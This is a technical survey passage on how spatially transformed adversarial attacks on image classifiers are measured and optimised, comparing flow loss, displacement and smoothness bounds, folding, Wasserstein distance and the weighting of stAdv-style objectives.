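$$R_{\text{smooth}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_p\left(\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\right\|^2+\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial v}\right\|^2\right),$$

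where the derivatives are in practice differences between adjacent pixels. Under this penalty the cut scores 31 times as much as the stretch.

Xiao and colleagues minimise unsquared lengths but report squared ones. Their appendix gives the size of their flows as

$$\mathrm{TV}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_p\sum_{q\in N(p)}\|f_p-f_q\|^2},$$

which has the same ingredients as the flow loss but can rank deformations differently.

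### How far the pixels move

The appendix also gives the root-mean-square (RMS) displacement, which Xiao and colleagues call the flow's $L_2$:

$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_p\|f_p\|^2}.$$

RMS displacement describes the typical movement and gives little information about the extremes. On a 32-by-32 image, an RMS displacement of 0.1 pixels could mean that every pixel moves by a tenth of a pixel, or that one pixel moves by 3.2 pixels and the rest stay still.

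Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, another attack that deforms images, use the maximum displacement,

$$\delta=\max_p\|f_p\|.$$

The maximum displacement $\delta$ is the easiest measure to interpret, because no pixel takes its value from further away than $\delta$. For ImageNet photographs, which are 224 or 299 pixels across, they count an attack as successful only if $\delta$ is at most 3. The maximum displacement doesn't depend on how many pixels move, or whether they move together.

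Alaifari and colleagues point out that neither number is a distance between two images, since different flows can produce the same picture. For example, shifting a pattern of one-pixel stripes by two pixels leaves it unchanged, except possibly at the border, although $\delta$ is 2. So these numbers describe the flow the attacker used. A tester who has only the original and the altered image would have to search for the smallest flow that turns one into the other. Often no such flow exists, because a warp can't make a pixel brighter than the brightest pixel of the original.

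### The smoothness bound and bending energy

A small maximum displacement doesn't guarantee a natural-looking picture. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, show a digit that looks badly pixelated although its pixels have moved only slightly, because each pixel moved independently of its neighbours. They therefore add a second limit, the smoothness bound $\gamma$:

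$$\max\big(|\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q|,\;|\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q|\big)\le\gamma\quad\text{for every }p\text{ and every }q\in N(p).$$

A single pair of neighbours whose displacements differ by more than $\gamma$ breaks the bound. The gentle stretch needs a $\gamma$ of only 0.032, whereas the cut needs 1. But the bound allows a shift of any length, and small differences can accumulate. With $\gamma=0.1$, the displacements of two pixels 30 columns apart may differ by three pixels. Ruoss and colleagues therefore use $\gamma$ together with $\delta$ to prove that a classifier's answer can't change.

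Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, also wanted a hard limit. They look for one flow that fools a classifier on many images. They object that a weighted flow loss leaves the size of the distortion unclear, since the right weight may differ between datasets. Instead, they compute the root-mean-square difference between pixels and their neighbours separately for each of the four neighbour directions, and require the largest of the four results to stay within a budget of 0.1.

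They then treat this as a limit on every pair of neighbours, but an average can be small while one term is large. If one interior pixel of a 32-by-32 image moves by a whole pixel, the formula gives 0.044, well within the budget, although that pixel's displacement differs from its neighbours' by 1. They also interpret a budget of 0.1 as letting about a tenth of each pixel's brightness move by one pixel, which is wrong for shifts, because a shift of any length scores zero. Limiting every pair requires checking each one, as Ruoss and colleagues do.

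Bending energy uses second derivatives. Friedrich and colleagues take it from earlier work on aligning medical scans and use it as their other penalty. In two dimensions it is

$$B(f)=\frac1n\sum_p\left(\left\|\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial u^2}\right\|^2+\left\|\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial v^2}\right\|^2+2\left\|\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial u\,\partial v}\right\|^2\right).$$

Close to any point, a smooth deformation is nearly a shift combined with a turn, a stretch or a slant. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) proves this for deformations with second derivatives. Bending energy measures only the part of the deformation that remains, so it is zero for every rotation and uniform enlargement. It is a useful extra penalty but a poor budget, because zooming a picture to twice its size produces no bending energy.

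### Folding

A flow can also fold the image over itself. The lookup positions $p+f_p$ normally run in the same left-to-right and top-to-bottom order as the output pixels themselves. If the order reverses somewhere, part of the picture appears mirrored, and some of it appears more than once. The usual test is the Jacobian determinant,

$$\det J=\left(1+\frac{\partial\Delta u}{\partial u}\right)\left(1+\frac{\partial\Delta v}{\partial v}\right)-\frac{\partial\Delta u}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial\Delta v}{\partial u}.$$

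The absolute value of the Jacobian determinant is the area of the original that one output pixel covers. When the determinant is 1, the area is unchanged. Above 1, the flow shrinks that part of the picture, and between 0 and 1, it magnifies it. At 0, a patch of the output collapses onto a line or a point of the original, and below 0, the image has folded. On a pixel grid, a tester can approximate the derivatives with differences between adjacent pixels and check for determinants of zero or less.

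For example, suppose the pixel in column 10 takes its value from one column to the right, while its neighbours keep their own values. The pixels in columns 10 and 11 then both have column 11's original value. The displacement drops by 1 between them, so the determinant there is $1-1=0$. If the pixel in column 10 instead took its value from 1.5 columns to the right, the determinant would be $-0.5$.

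A smoothness bound below one half rules folding out. All four derivatives are then at most $\gamma$ in size, so

$$\det J\ge(1-\gamma)^2-\gamma^2=1-2\gamma>0.$$

The flow loss gives no such guarantee, because it can stay small when the fold affects only one pixel.

### Three flows compared

The table lists the measures for three flows on a 32-by-32 grid: a one-pixel shift of the whole image, a 2-degree rotation about the centre, and a one-pixel shift of a single interior pixel.

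| Measure | Shift by 1 pixel | Rotation by 2° | One pixel moved by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow loss | 0 | about 138 | 8 |
| RMS displacement | 1 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Maximum displacement $\delta$ | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Smallest sufficient $\gamma$ | 0 | 0.035 | 1 |
| Bending energy | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Smallest Jacobian determinant | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the rotation, a pixel at distance $r$ from the centre moves by $2r\sin 1^\circ$, or about $0.035r$. The corner pixels are 21.9 pixels from the centre and move by 0.77 pixels. The displacements of any two neighbours differ by 0.035, and the 3,968 differences add up to about 138. The single pixel's displacement differs by 1 from that of each of its four neighbours, and each pair counts twice, so the total is 8.

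The rotation has by far the largest flow loss of the three. The shift has the largest RMS displacement, the shift and the single pixel tie on maximum displacement, and the single pixel needs by far the largest $\gamma$. Squaring can also change the order. The TV statistic that Xiao and colleagues report is 0.069 for the rotation and 0.088 for the single pixel, whereas their flow loss is larger for the rotation.

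These rankings determine which deformations a budget allows. A flow-loss budget of 10 allows the shift and the single-pixel deformation but excludes the rotation, although a 2-degree turn leaves the content of a photograph clear. An RMS budget of 0.1 allows only the single-pixel deformation. A maximum displacement of 0.8 allows only the rotation, and a smoothness bound of 0.1 allows both the rotation and the shift.

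Displacing one pixel does little harm, but if a hundred scattered pixels moved the same way, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ would stay at 1 while the picture became visibly speckled. To allow small shifts and turns but exclude speckle, a tester can combine $\delta\le1$ with $\gamma\le0.1$. No bound on a single measure in the table does this as directly, because bounding neighbour differences alone also allows very long shifts.

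The displacement of a rotation shrinks steadily to zero at the centre, and $\gamma$ is the sine of the angle everywhere, so even a rotation of 10 degrees needs a $\gamma$ of only 0.17. The calculation above therefore doesn't support the claim by Ruoss and colleagues that even small rotations need a large $\gamma$ because of a singularity at the centre. They are right about the other difficulty they mention, which is that pixels far from the centre move a long way.

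### Why the gradient of the displacement matters

The mathematical case for measuring how displacement varies across an image, and not only its length, comes from work on signals. If a picture with 100 thin stripes is stretched by 1%, the stripes at the far edge move by a whole stripe width or more, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison shows little agreement there. Yet the picture as a whole and every small part of it have hardly changed. The gradient of the displacement is also small, at 0.01 everywhere.

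Stéphane Mallat turned this into a condition on how a program should represent a signal: when a deformation is small, the representation should change by at most a constant times the size of the deformation. *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011) proves this for the scattering transform, which passes a signal through wavelet filters (filters tuned to detail of different sizes), takes absolute values, repeats these steps and averages the results over windows of width $2^J$. The theorem requires the gradient of the displacement to be at most 1/2. Apart from a logarithmic factor on the middle term, the change is then at most a constant times

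$$2^{-J}\|f\|_\infty+\|\nabla f\|_\infty+\|Hf\|_\infty .$$

The first term is the maximum displacement divided by the width of the averaging window. The second is the largest gradient, which corresponds to the smoothness bound, and the third is the largest second derivative, which corresponds to bending energy. As the window grows, the first term goes to zero, and so does the size of a pure shift, as in the flow loss.

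The gradient condition also prevents folding. If the gradient is below 1 everywhere, the displacements of two points differ by less than the distance between the points, so the two points can't land in the same place. On a pixel grid, a $\gamma$ of 1/4 is small enough to satisfy Mallat's stricter limit of 1/2.

The second derivatives turn out to be less essential. *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity* (2022) proves a slightly weaker bound for Lipschitz deformations, in which the displacements of two points differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. The smoothness bound imposes the same requirement on a pixel grid, so it has some theoretical support even when the flow has corners.

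The theorem explains why a sensible measure can treat a long, uniform shift as a smaller deformation than a short, jagged one. It covers only filters chosen in advance rather than learned, so it guarantees nothing about an ordinary image classifier, which may respond very strongly to a deformation with a small gradient. It doesn't cover human vision either.

### From displacement to pixel change

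The flow measures take no account of what is in the picture. The same flow that does nothing to a clear sky can visibly bend the edge of a building. To first order, the change in a pixel's value is the image gradient multiplied by the displacement:

$$\hat{x}_p-x_p\approx\nabla x_p\cdot f_p .$$

The gradient $\nabla x_p$ is the change in brightness per pixel at $p$ in the horizontal and vertical directions. It is close to zero in flat areas and largest at edges, but movement along an edge has no effect because the brightness doesn't change in that direction.

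Suppose that the brightness rises by 0.5 per pixel, half of the full range, and the flow moves the pixel by only a tenth of its width in the direction of the slope. The value changes by 0.05, which is already above the common $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. To stay within this budget on the same slope, the pixel could move by at most 0.063 of its width.

Attacks exploit this relation. ADef solves for the smallest flow, in the least-squares sense, that should bring the image to the classifier's decision boundary. Before smoothing, the solution at each pixel is proportional to the image gradient multiplied by the classifier's gradient, so the flow concentrates on edges. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern in their visualisations. In one photograph, nearly 90% of the flow fell on a mountain bike, although other objects were in view.

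Alaifari and colleagues report both displacement and pixel change. On the Inception-v3 classifier, their successful attacks had an average maximum displacement of 0.60 pixels and an average $L_\infty$ distance of 0.20, about 26 times the 2/255 that they give as a common ImageNet budget. On one MNIST classifier, the averages were 1.20 pixels and 0.75. Handwritten digits have hard edges between ink and blank paper, so each pixel of movement changes the pixel values more.

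The first-order formula also shows that a sub-pixel warp is a restricted pixel perturbation. If the maximum displacement is $\delta$, the value at pixel $p$ changes by at most about $\delta\|\nabla x_p\|$, so the limit at each pixel depends on the image gradient there. In a colour image, the three channels share one flow vector, which restricts the change further.

In a greyscale picture with texture everywhere, however, those restrictions are weak. An attacker who wants to change pixel $p$ by an amount $r_p$ can choose

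$$f_p=\frac{r_p\,\nabla x_p}{\|\nabla x_p\|^2},$$

and so reproduce almost any faint noise pattern as a flow. Such a flow would be very jagged, since noise changes from one pixel to the next. A limit on $\delta$ alone would therefore let ordinary pixel noise back in through the warp, and it is the smoothness bound that keeps most of it out.

The approximation holds only for small movements. For one-pixel stripes, it correctly predicts a change of 1 when a pixel moves by one, but it predicts a change of 2 when a pixel moves by two, although the true change is zero.

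### Units, image size and code

A flow measure means little without its units. Xiao and colleagues list the average size of their flows on three datasets but don't give a unit. The coordinates could be in pixels, in fractions of the image's width, or on the scale from −1 to 1 that many image-warping programs use. The table converts their RMS figures to pixels under each assumption.

| Dataset (image width) | Reported RMS | If in pixels | If in widths | If on a −1 to 1 scale |
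|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-compatible (299) | 0.000211 | 0.0002 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| MNIST (28) | 0.0518 | 0.052 | 1.45 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 (32) | 0.00276 | 0.0028 | 0.088 | 0.044 |

The flow figures for the large photographs seem unlikely to be in pixels. A movement of 0.0002 of a pixel across the sharpest possible edge changes the value by about a twentieth of one 8-bit step. Even if the whole flow were concentrated in one pixel, that pixel would move by only 0.063 of a pixel, a tenth of the average maximum in ADef's ImageNet attacks. This isn't proof, and the unit can only be confirmed from the code behind the figures.

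The stadv package, a public reimplementation by Dumont (2018), measures flow in pixels. Its warping function adds the flow directly to each pixel's row and column number. But the package is a separate program, so its convention doesn't establish the unit of the published figures.

The ratio of the two reported statistics, TV and RMS displacement, doesn't depend on the unit. Half of TV is roughly the typical difference between neighbouring vectors, and dividing it by the RMS displacement gives 0.08 for MNIST, 0.40 for CIFAR-10 and 0.68 for the large photographs. These are ratios of averages, and the MNIST figures vary widely between images. On the photographs, neighbouring vectors typically differed by about two thirds of the length of a typical vector. The photographs' flows therefore seem better described as very small than as locally smooth, which is how Xiao and colleagues describe their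 flows.

Dumont's code also differs from the usual reading of the flow loss by comparing each pixel with its four diagonal neighbours. This may come from the original paper, which uses the same symbol for a pixel's neighbours as for the four corners around a sampling point. For the 2-degree rotation, the diagonal version gives about 198 instead of 138. More seriously, it misses a checkerboard flow, in which pixels on the "black" squares move one way and those on the "white" squares another. Diagonal neighbours always have the same colour, so this very jagged flow adds nothing to the loss away from the border.

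The flow loss also depends on how the function treats the border. According to the stadv documentation, it copies the outermost vectors beyond the edge of the image by default, so a uniform shift has zero flow loss. Another setting surrounds the image with zero vectors to discourage movement at the border. With that setting, a one-pixel shift of a 32-by-32 image has a flow loss of 252, more than the 2-degree rotation has under the default. The package's demonstration uses the zero vectors.

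Image size changes most of the measures even when the deformation looks the same. A 2-degree rotation of a 299-by-299 image has a maximum displacement of 7.4 pixels, an RMS displacement of 4.3 pixels and a flow loss of about 12,400, which is 90 times the value for the small image. The smallest sufficient $\gamma$ is still 0.035, because enlarging an image and its warp together increases the displacements in proportion to the width but doesn't change the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. A budget in pixels therefore needs to come with an image size, since three pixels are 1% of the width of a 299-pixel photograph but 11% of the width of an MNIST image.

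### Wasserstein distance

Another geometric measure does without a flow field. The Wasserstein distance is the earth mover's distance with positions taken into account: brightness is the mass, and the cost of moving it depends on how far across the picture it travels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed it as a threat metric. They scale both images so that their values sum to 1 and define

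$$d_W(x,\hat{x})=\min_{\Pi\ge0}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij},\qquad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad\sum_i\Pi_{ij}=\hat{x}_j .$$

Here $\Pi_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the cost of moving one unit of mass from $i$ to $j$. If the cost is the distance in pixels, shifting a bright object on a black background by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, whatever the object looks like. The distance between the one-pixel stripes and their shifted copy is therefore also 1, although their $L_2$ distance was the largest possible.

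Wong and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a six-pixel image. Shifting it by one pixel is a small change under the Wasserstein distance but a large one under $L_\infty$, while greying the whole image slightly is large under the Wasserstein distance and small under $L_\infty$. Larger images don't always show this contrast as clearly. In a 32-by-32 image whose left half is black and right half is white, moving the edge by one pixel and filling the border with white gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.50. Changing every pixel by 8/255 towards grey also gives 0.50, because about 3% of the mass moves 16 columns on average.

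Their budget is also small. A radius of 0.1 allows 10% of the mass to move by one pixel, so a bright object can shift by a tenth of a pixel but not by a whole one. Even within that radius, their attack reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7% to 3%.

The computation is much harder than clipping pixel values, because a transport plan for a 32-by-32 greyscale image has more than a million entries and the attack has to bring the image back into the allowed set after every step. Wong and colleagues add an entropy term to the problem, which lets a variant of the Sinkhorn algorithm find an approximate solution quickly, and they let mass move only to nearby pixels. They note that the resulting images still lie within the radius, though they may not be the closest allowed ones.

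That approximation weakened the attack. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tested it on random vectors of 400 values with radii of 0.5 and 1.0, and computed the exact distance of each result. The distances were always much smaller than the radius. The attack was using only part of its budget, so a classifier that resisted it could look more robust than it was. A tester who uses this method should compute the exact distance of the final images and not rely on the radius given to the program.

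*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) makes the same algorithm more efficient and measures common real-world alterations. The Wasserstein distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the alteration, but the $L_2$ distance didn't. This is expected for shifts, since moving the same pixel mass twice as far doubles the Wasserstein distance.

Because the images are scaled to a total of 1, doubling every value of a dim picture leaves the distance at zero, and the same radius lets an attacker move more brightness in a bright picture than in a dark one. The Wasserstein distance also has no equivalent of the smoothness bound, so mass from one pixel can split and go in several directions, and mass from neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions. A one-pixel shift scores zero under Zhang and colleagues' limit on neighbour differences but exceeds Wong and colleagues'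 radius tenfold, although Zhang and colleagues describe their limit as roughly similar to a Wasserstein budget.

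## Combining the flow loss with an adversarial loss

A zero flow has the smallest possible flow loss, so minimising the flow loss alone does not require altering the image. To find an adversarial warp, stAdv adds an adversarial loss and minimises the weighted sum of the two losses.

### The objective and its confidence term

Xiao and colleagues look for the flow

$$f^*=\arg\min_f\; L_{\text{adv}}(x,f)+\tau L_{\text{flow}}(f),\qquad L_{\text{adv}}=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(\hat{x})_i-Z(\hat{x})_t,\;\kappa\Big),$$

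where $\hat{x}$ is the warp that $f$ produces, $Z(\hat{x})$ are its logits and $t$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The margin is the strongest other logit minus the target's logit, so it stays positive until the target wins. The attack uses the margin because the label itself jumps from one class to the next and gives an optimiser no slope to follow.

The weight $\tau$ sets the trade-off between the flow loss and the adversarial margin. At $\tau=0.05$, increasing the flow loss by one unit lowers the total loss only if the margin falls by more than 0.05. Carlini and Wagner put their constant $c$ in front of the adversarial loss instead, so $\tau=0.05$ corresponds to $c=20$.

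Xiao and colleagues print the confidence term $\kappa$ with the wrong sign in their formula. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses $-\kappa$, so the loss keeps falling until the target leads by $\kappa$. Dumont's package also uses $-\kappa$, and its tests include two sets of made-up logits. The target trails by 1.4 in the first set and leads by 68.3 in the second, so with $\kappa=10$ the losses are 1.4 and −10. The printed formula gives 10 for both. With that formula, the adversarial loss is flat once the target trails by less than 10, so the flow loss would pull the search back towards the original image before the label changed.

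The error doesn't affect the published results, because Xiao and colleagues set $\kappa=0$, where the two formulas agree. But anyone who copies the formula and raises $\kappa$ to make misclassifications more confident will instead get fewer of them. *SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) prints the same positive sign for a later attack that moves only the pixels of the main object.

At $\kappa=0$ the adversarial loss is zero as soon as the target logit equals the largest other logit, and the optimiser then reduces only the flow loss. It therefore tends to finish with the two logits tied, where rounding the image to 8 bits can restore the original label. A small positive $\kappa$, with the correct sign in the loss, avoids this.

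### One run from start to finish

1. Choose a starting flow. Xiao and colleagues don't give theirs. Dumont's demonstration draws both components of every vector at random between 0 and 1 pixel.
2. Warp the original image by the current flow.
3. Run the classifier on the warp and read off the logits.
4. Compute the adversarial loss from the logits and the flow loss from the flow, multiply the flow loss by the weight, and add the two.
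5. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to every flow vector, and use L-BFGS to choose a new flow.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the total stops falling, then check which label the classifier gives.

L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser. Plain gradient descent uses only the current slope, whereas L-BFGS also uses its most recent steps (20 in Dumont's package) to estimate how the slope is changing, which helps determine how far to move. Xiao and colleagues combine it with a backtracking line search, which shortens a proposed step until the loss falls enough. In the package's usage guide, *stAdv*, the user inserts the warp as an extra layer directly after the network's input. Back-propagation then computes the gradient, and the network's own weights don't change.

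Dumont's demonstration turns a handwritten 0 into a 2 with a flow-loss weight of 0.05. A random start of this kind has a flow loss of about 1,700 on a 28-by-28 image, which contributes about 84 to the total loss. After 8 iterations and 73 evaluations of the network, the total is 3.04. The network now classifies the image as a 2, so the adversarial loss is zero and the total consists entirely of weighted flow loss. The unweighted flow loss has therefore fallen to about 61.

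The optimiser stopped because the total was no longer falling. It would have stopped then even if the label had not changed, so step 6 checks the label. Users can set other stopping conditions, according to the stadv documentation. Stopping at the first wrong label would save time, but would usually leave the warp more distorted than necessary.

### What the weight does

Suppose that an attacker has settled on one pattern of movement and can only scale it by a number $s\ge0$. At $s=0$ the image is unaltered. The margin is $3-6s$ and the flow loss is $20s$, so with $\kappa=0$ the total is

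$$J(s)=\max(3-6s,\,0)+20\tau s .$$

The slope of the total is $20\tau-6$ up to $s=0.5$. Beyond that point the margin no longer affects the slope, which is $20\tau$, so the total can only rise.

| Weight $\tau$ | Total at $s=0$ | Total at $s=0.5$ | Minimum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3 | 0.005 | $s=0.5$ | Reaches the decision boundary |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.5 | $s=0.5$ | Reaches the decision boundary |
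| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | Anywhere from 0 to 0.5 | Undecided |
| 0.4 | 3 | 4 | $s=0$ | Returns the original image |

The result changes at $\tau=6/20=0.3$, where increasing the flow adds exactly as much weighted flow loss as it removes from the margin. Below 0.3, the weight doesn't affect the result. Above it, the search fails, although the same flow would still fool the classifier. A tester who sees an unchanged label and a flow close to zero should lower the weight before concluding that the classifier is robust.

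A real search adjusts thousands of vectors, so the weight also affects which flow the search finds. Xiao and colleagues used a weight of 0.05 in their main experiments. For the images in their appendix, they tried weights from 0.0005 to 0.05 and chose the one that fooled the classifier with the least deformation.

A flow-loss weight that works for one image size may be useless for another, because the flow loss grows with image size. At a weight of 0.05, a 2-degree rotation adds 6.9 to the total loss for a 32-by-32 image but 620 for a 299-by-299 image, which is more than any realistic margin in the adversarial loss could offset.

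The flow loss also depends on the program used to compute it. Dumont's includes diagonal neighbours, which raises the small image's value from 6.9 to 9.9. The notebook *Demo code for ICDM 2020 paper*, which accompanies the universal attack of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, uses their root-mean-square difference and pads the flow with zeros. It gives about 0.12 for the same rotation, or 0.006 if multiplied by the same weight.

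### Success rates on undefended classifiers

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues reported that stAdv made three MNIST networks predict the attacker's chosen label in 99.95% to 100% of attempts. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 99.56% of the time against a ResNet-32 and 98.84% against a much larger wide ResNet-34. All five networks classified at least 93% of unaltered test images correctly, and none had a defence.

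These rates show that moving pixels is enough to fool an ordinary network. They don't show much about how much movement it takes, because the attack penalized movement but didn't limit it. The flow sizes in the appendix can't supply this information, because they come from the runs with searched weights. They are also averages with standard deviations, so they don't show what share of images needed a large deformation.

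Success rate alone doesn't indicate how much stAdv distorts an image. Two later groups ran it on ImageNet photographs and got similar success rates, but the average distortion differed more than sevenfold. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), by Aydin, Sen and colleagues, stAdv fooled the classifier on 98.8% of images, with an average LPIPS of 0.021 between original and warp. (LPIPS is a learned image distance, and lower means more alike.) In tests by Liu and colleagues, it succeeded on 100% of images, with an average LPIPS of 0.1595. The two groups used different networks, image sizes and settings, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

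A more useful report would give the share of all images, including those on which the attack fails, for which it succeeds at or below each value of the maximum displacement $\delta$, and the same for the smoothness bound $\gamma$. Aydin and colleagues average LPIPS over successful attacks only, which can make an attack look better if it fails on the difficult images.

### Penalty or budget

*Joint Adversarial Training* objects to the flow-loss penalty because it has no direct connection to a measurable attack strength, which a tester needs to compare models. In the one-parameter example, suppose a developer halves every logit of the classifier. Every image keeps its label, and the flow with $s=0.5$ still reaches the decision boundary, but the margin is now $1.5-3s$, so the attack stops reaching the boundary once the weight exceeds 0.15. At a weight of 0.2, the attack succeeds on the original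 classifier and fails on the halved one, so the tester would report a gain in robustness that doesn't exist. With a hard limit on the flow loss, the two classifiers give the same result, because the boundary lies at a flow loss of 10 for both.

*Joint Adversarial Training* therefore limits the maximum displacement to a budget $\varepsilon$. The search starts from a random flow within the budget. If $g_p$ is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the displacement of pixel $p$, each step is

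$$f_p\leftarrow f_p+\alpha\,\frac{g_p}{\|g_p\|},\qquad\text{then}\qquad f_p\leftarrow f_p\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|f_p\|}\right).$$

Every vector moves by the same length $\alpha$ in its own best direction, and any vector longer than $\varepsilon$ is shortened to $\varepsilon$. This is PGD applied to flow vectors instead of brightness values, and it is fast enough to run inside a training loop, where the paper considers L-BFGS too slow. The paper recommends setting $\varepsilon$ to about 1% of the image's width, or 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10.

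The step divides by zero in a perfectly flat patch, where the gradient is zero, so a program needs to add a small constant to the denominator. In a nearly flat patch, the step still moves the vectors by the full $\alpha$ although this barely affects the loss, which makes the root-mean-square displacement larger than necessary for the attack.

Neighbouring vectors can also differ. According to the paper, the images look less like the originals as the budget approaches one pixel, because there is no smoothness penalty. A smoothness bound would help, but enforcing it means adjusting neighbouring vectors together, which is harder than shortening each one separately.

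*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) also replaces the flow loss with a limit. It clips the horizontal and vertical components of each flow vector separately, so a diagonal vector can be $\sqrt2$ times as long as the limit. Its limit of 0.3 allows lengths up to 0.42, so it isn't the same budget as 0.3 in *Joint Adversarial Training*, even if both are in pixels.

They use cross-entropy, the usual training loss, instead of the margin. Sun and colleagues prove that its gradient has the same direction as that of a smoothed margin, but is shorter by the factor

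$$r=\frac{\sum_{i\neq y}e^{Z_i}}{\sum_i e^{Z_i}},$$

which is the probability that the classifier gives to all the wrong labels together. If the classifier is 99.9% sure of the true label $y$, the gradient is a thousandth as long. This doesn't matter for their attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient. In a weighted sum it would matter a great deal, because the flow loss could overwhelm the cross-entropy whenever the classifier was confident.

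SSTA also has a budget, but it changes during the search. Liu and colleagues start with a small region of the main object and a small limit on the flow, such as 0.01, then update both, enlarging the region if the attack hasn't succeeded. The attack fools five networks on 99.86% to 100% of images. Since each image may end with a different budget, these rates don't show which network is more robust. The final budgets would, but the published tables list only success rates and image-quality scores.

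ADef, by Alaifari and colleagues, works without a weight. It finds its least-squares flow by treating the classifier as linear for one step. Let $m$ be the lead of the true label over another label, and let

$$a_p=\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_p}\,\nabla x_p$$

be the change in that lead per pixel of movement at $p$, for a greyscale image. The flow with the smallest sum of squared lengths that brings the lead to zero is

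$$f_p=-\,\frac{m\,a_p}{\sum_q\|a_q\|^2}.$$

For example, if $m$ is 3 and the sum in the denominator is 36, the whole flow has a Euclidean length of $3/6=0.5$ pixels. ADef smooths this flow, warps the image, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. Halving all the logits halves both $m$ and $a_p$ and leaves the flow unchanged, so ADef avoids the problem with logit scale. A result on ImageNet counts as a success only within the 3-pixel limit, so the success rate can be compared between models. However, the search minimises squared lengths and may miss a flow with a smaller maximum displacement.

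To compare two classifiers, a tester should fix one budget, in stated units and for one image size, and run the same search on both. A penalty attack can also work if the tester repeats it on each image with different weights and keeps the smallest flow that fools the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues tuned their constant this way for pixel changes. Either method gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a better search might find a smaller flow that succeeds.

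### Searching over fewer numbers

stAdv adjusts one vector per pixel, which comes to about 179,000 numbers for a 299-by-299 photograph. Such a dense flow can describe any movement, including very jagged ones, so the attack needs a smoothness penalty or bound. A spline avoids most of the jaggedness by construction. The attacker moves a few control points, and a formula spreads their movement smoothly over the rest of the image.

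In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) use nine control points, which leaves 18 numbers to search over. They attack a classifier for radar images of military vehicles. They had found that such classifiers rely heavily on the background, so they let the eight outer points move further than the central one, where the vehicle is. They interpolate between the points with a thin-plate spline, whose basis function is $r^2\ln r$ at distance $r$ from a control point. The spline has the least bending energy of all smooth surfaces through the same control values.

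The attack averages gradients over several warped copies of the image, because a single gradient with respect to so few points can be noisy. It then takes a step and returns any point that has exceeded its displacement limit to that limit. Across eight undefended networks, it succeeded on an average of 78.6% of the images that the network had classified correctly. PGD succeeded on 73.0%, with a higher LPIPS (0.34 against 0.29). That is a weak result for PGD on undefended networks, since it succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image in the tests by Aydin and colleagues. The ranking also depends on the pixel budget the authors chose to compare with their displacement limits, and the two have no common unit. The experiment still shows that 18 numbers can be enough to make a network misclassify most of these images.

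When Zhang, Qin and colleagues raised the limit for either the centre or the background, both success and LPIPS generally increased. These limits apply only to the control points. The points lie at the centres of a 3-by-3 grid of cells, so the outermost are a third of the image's width from the middle, and the edge is half a width away. If the attack stretches the image evenly, the edge moves 1.5 times as far as the outermost control points. A tester who wants to state a maximum displacement therefore has to compute it from the full flow.

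Chroma-Shift, the method of Aydin and colleagues, keeps a dense flow but applies it only to colour. It splits the image into brightness (Y) and two colour channels (U and V), warps the colour channels, and recombines them with the original brightness. Edges in brightness stay in place while the colour moves, and people see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness. The method uses no smoothness penalty. It can optionally write each component of the flow as $\tanh(f')$ and search over $f'$, which keeps the component between −1 and 1 pixel without clipping.

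| Attack | CIFAR-10: fooled | CIFAR-10: LPIPS | ImageNet photographs: fooled | ImageNet photographs: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 97.3% | 0.021 | 98.8% | 0.021 |
| Chroma-Shift, no limit | 98.1% | 0.009 | 96.1% | 0.009 |
| Chroma-Shift, up to 1 pixel per component | 88.8% | 0.006 | 86.8% | 0.008 |
| C&W | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.013 |

Chroma-Shift's LPIPS is less than half of stAdv's at a similar success rate. On CIFAR-10, however, the C&W pixel attack does at least as well on both measures, so the case for moving colour instead of changing pixel values is weaker there. Aydin and colleagues left out images with little colour, 1,467 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-10, because a grey picture has no colour for the attack to move.

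Chroma-Shift moves only the colour, so the object's outline stays in place. A $\delta$ of 1 therefore describes a much smaller visible change for Chroma-Shift than for stAdv, and the two attacks shouldn't be given the same limit on $\delta$.

### A use with no attacker

Friedrich and colleagues use the same kind of search to find skull deformations, but their aim is not to deceive the classifiers. Surgeons who plan facial feminization surgery, which many transgender women seek, lack a quantitative guide to which parts of a particular skull to change. The deformation itself is useful because it shows where the bone would have to change and by how much.

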